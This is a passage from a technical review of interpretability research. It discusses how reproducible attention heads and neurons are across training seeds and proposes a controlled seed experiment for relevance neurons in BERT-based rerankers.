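$A(p)$ is the head's table of attention weights on prompt $p$, written as one long vector, $P$ is a set of 100 prompts, and $N$ is the number of copies. In an architecture with eight layers of eight heads, average stability fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers were also the least stable in the other deep architectures, and the gap between the most and least stable layers widened with depth. Allowing heads to match heads in other layers raised the scores slightly but did not change the pattern.

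A stability of 0.70 does not mean that 70% of the heads recur. Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated heads have some similarity, and the formula picks the best of eight or more candidates. Two heads in the reference copy may also match the same head in another copy. Short prompts make unrelated heads look especially similar. In these models a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token always gives itself a weight of 1. Take one head that attends only to the current token and another that spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens it may use. Their cosine similarity is

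$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac1i}$$

which is 0.68 for a prompt of five tokens and 0.30 for one of fifty. Bali and colleagues found that stability falls sharply as prompts get longer, and part of that fall may be arithmetic.

The dip in the middle layers has a similar complication, because heads there also resemble the other heads in their own layer the least. If the heads in an early layer are much alike, any of them will have a good match in another copy of the model. The researchers present low stability and high distinctiveness as two findings, but the high distinctiveness may partly cause the low stability. Comparing each best match with the similarity of random pairs of heads in the same layers would show how much of the dip remains after accounting for this.

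Training with AdamW, which applies weight decay by shrinking all weights slightly at each step, made attention heads clearly more stable in the eight- and twelve-layer models with feed-forward steps and left perplexity nearly unchanged. The researchers tried it because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The experiment changed the training rather than only measuring a correlation, so it is good evidence that the training recipe affects how reproducible heads are.

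Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it, which fits the idea that different sets of heads can together perform the same function. But they used a different measure for the stream, centred kernel alignment, which ignores rotations of the token vectors, so we can't tell from the scores how much more stable the stream is.

In the same study, when heads were switched off one at a time, unstable heads in later layers tended to matter more for prediction than stable ones, although the correlations within layers were small and noisy. If this holds for rerankers, searching only among heads that recur in every run could miss some important ones.

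In the deeper models, the least stable layers were about 40% to 80% of the way through the network. In MiniLM, that range corresponds to layers 4 to 8, which contain nine of the 13 matching heads that Lu and colleagues traced. A MiniLM from a second training run might therefore match words with quite different heads. However, distillation could make MiniLM's heads more reproducible than those of GPT-like models, because every run that uses the same large model learns to imitate the same attention relations. Nobody appears to have tested whether it does.

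### Universal neurons

Single neurons recur much less often. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) correlated the activations of every pair of neurons across GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds, using 100 million tokens of text. Only 1 to 5% of the neurons were universal, meaning they had counterparts in the other models that consistently activated on the same inputs. The same share of MonoBERT-base's hidden units would be about 370 to 1,840 neurons.

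The other neurons may still contribute to a computation that recurs across models. Two models could represent the same information along the same number of directions but divide it differently among their neurons, so that no single pair of neurons correlates strongly. A low share of universal neurons is therefore much stronger evidence against individual neurons recurring than against the models sharing a computation.

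A top-1% set of MonoBERT-base also happens to contain about 370 neurons, and universal neurons might be overrepresented in it for reasons unrelated to relevance. Gurnee and colleagues found universal neurons that switch off attention heads, change how certain the model is about the next word, or make a particular group of words more or less likely. The later work on five GPT-2 models found that removing universal neurons significantly worsens predictions, especially when they are in the first layer. Like keystone neurons, universal neurons could therefore recur and matter for ranking without being specific to it.

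Neuron selections can also vary when the model stays the same. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) searched for circuits in two protein language models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, using five random seeds that apparently affected the search but not the training. The table shows how many of the components found in any search passed a threshold for consistency across the five searches.

| | Attention heads | Neurons |
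|---|---|---|
| ESM-3 | 149 of 180 (83%) | 3,394 of 9,461 (36%) |
| ESM-C | 102 of 124 (82%) | 3,510 of 19,233 (18%) |

The paper suggests that some neurons matter only for particular examples, and that keeping a fixed percentage of neurons in every layer adds noise. Both could affect relevance neurons too. If two rerankers shared 36% of their top neurons, we couldn't attribute the difference to the training seed without knowing how much the results of two searches on the same reranker overlap.

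### The missing seed experiment

No published study seems to compare sets of relevance neurons between rerankers fine-tuned with different seeds. None seems to include rerankers based on ModernBERT, DeBERTa, T5 or decoder-only language models in any comparison of these sets. Vast and colleagues left the newer encoders for later work, and they expect these models to go through the same stages but not necessarily to carry out each one in the same way. They excluded T5 because its prompts and separate decoder would complicate the analysis. Decoder-only rerankers have no [CLS] token, and tokens in a passage placed before the query can't attend to it, so the stages found in BERT cannot carry over to these rerankers unchanged.

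The basic experiment would fine-tune ten copies of one BERT-base checkpoint on the same MS MARCO data with the same loss, changing only the random seed that sets the classifier's starting weights, the data order and dropout. Ten runs give 45 pairs to compare, enough to reveal separate groups like those of K-NRM, although the pairs are not independent.

All ten models should then receive the same queries and passages, including those that some models get wrong. Vast and colleagues kept only correctly classified pairs in their 2024 study, but applying that filter to each run separately would give each model a different sample. With the pairwise NIG score, the top 1% in each model would be 369 feed-forward neurons, and two random sets of that size would share about four.

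To separate the effect of the seed from sampling noise, the researchers would split the queries into halves A and B. They would compare a model's top set of neurons on A with its own top set on B, and with another model's top set on B. Both comparisons contain the same kind of sampling noise, so any additional disagreement in the second comes from the training run. The researchers should report the full table of overlaps alongside the average.

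A further model, fine-tuned from the same checkpoint for sentiment analysis, would serve as a control for selectivity. Neurons that every task inherits from BERT would show up in its top set as well. Some invented results show how the three overlaps would work together:

| Same reranker, A and B | Two rerankers, A and B | Reranker and sentiment model | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 67% | 10% | stable neurons, fairly specific to ranking |
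| 70% | 67% | 60% | stable neurons that many tasks use |
| 70% | 25% | 10% | the neurons depend on the training run |
| 25% | 24% | 10% | too much sampling noise to judge the selection |

A paraphrase model would again be the stricter control.

The last step would be to take the indices of one reranker's top neurons and mean-ablate the neurons at those indices in another reranker. If that does as much damage as ablating the second model's own top neurons, the two models depend on the same units. If it does no more damage than ablating random neurons from the same layers, they don't. The random control needs many draws. In one experiment on attention heads in the language model Pythia 1B, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports an effect of 36% for a single random set, but an average of 8% for eight further sets. The paper recommends at least five draws whenever the control has a large or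 unexpected effect.

The same procedure could then start from several separately pre-trained BERT models, such as the MultiBERTs, a public set of models that differ only in their random seeds. Five of these checkpoints, with five fine-tuning runs each, would give 25 rerankers. Runs from the same checkpoint could be compared by neuron number, and runs from different checkpoints by matching neurons with correlated activations. Applying the correlation method to runs from the same checkpoint as well would keep the comparison fair. If runs from the same checkpoint agreed closely and runs from different checkpoints did not, pre-training would be the main source of the variation, and a list of relevance neurons would be valid only for rerankers fine-tuned from the same checkpoint.
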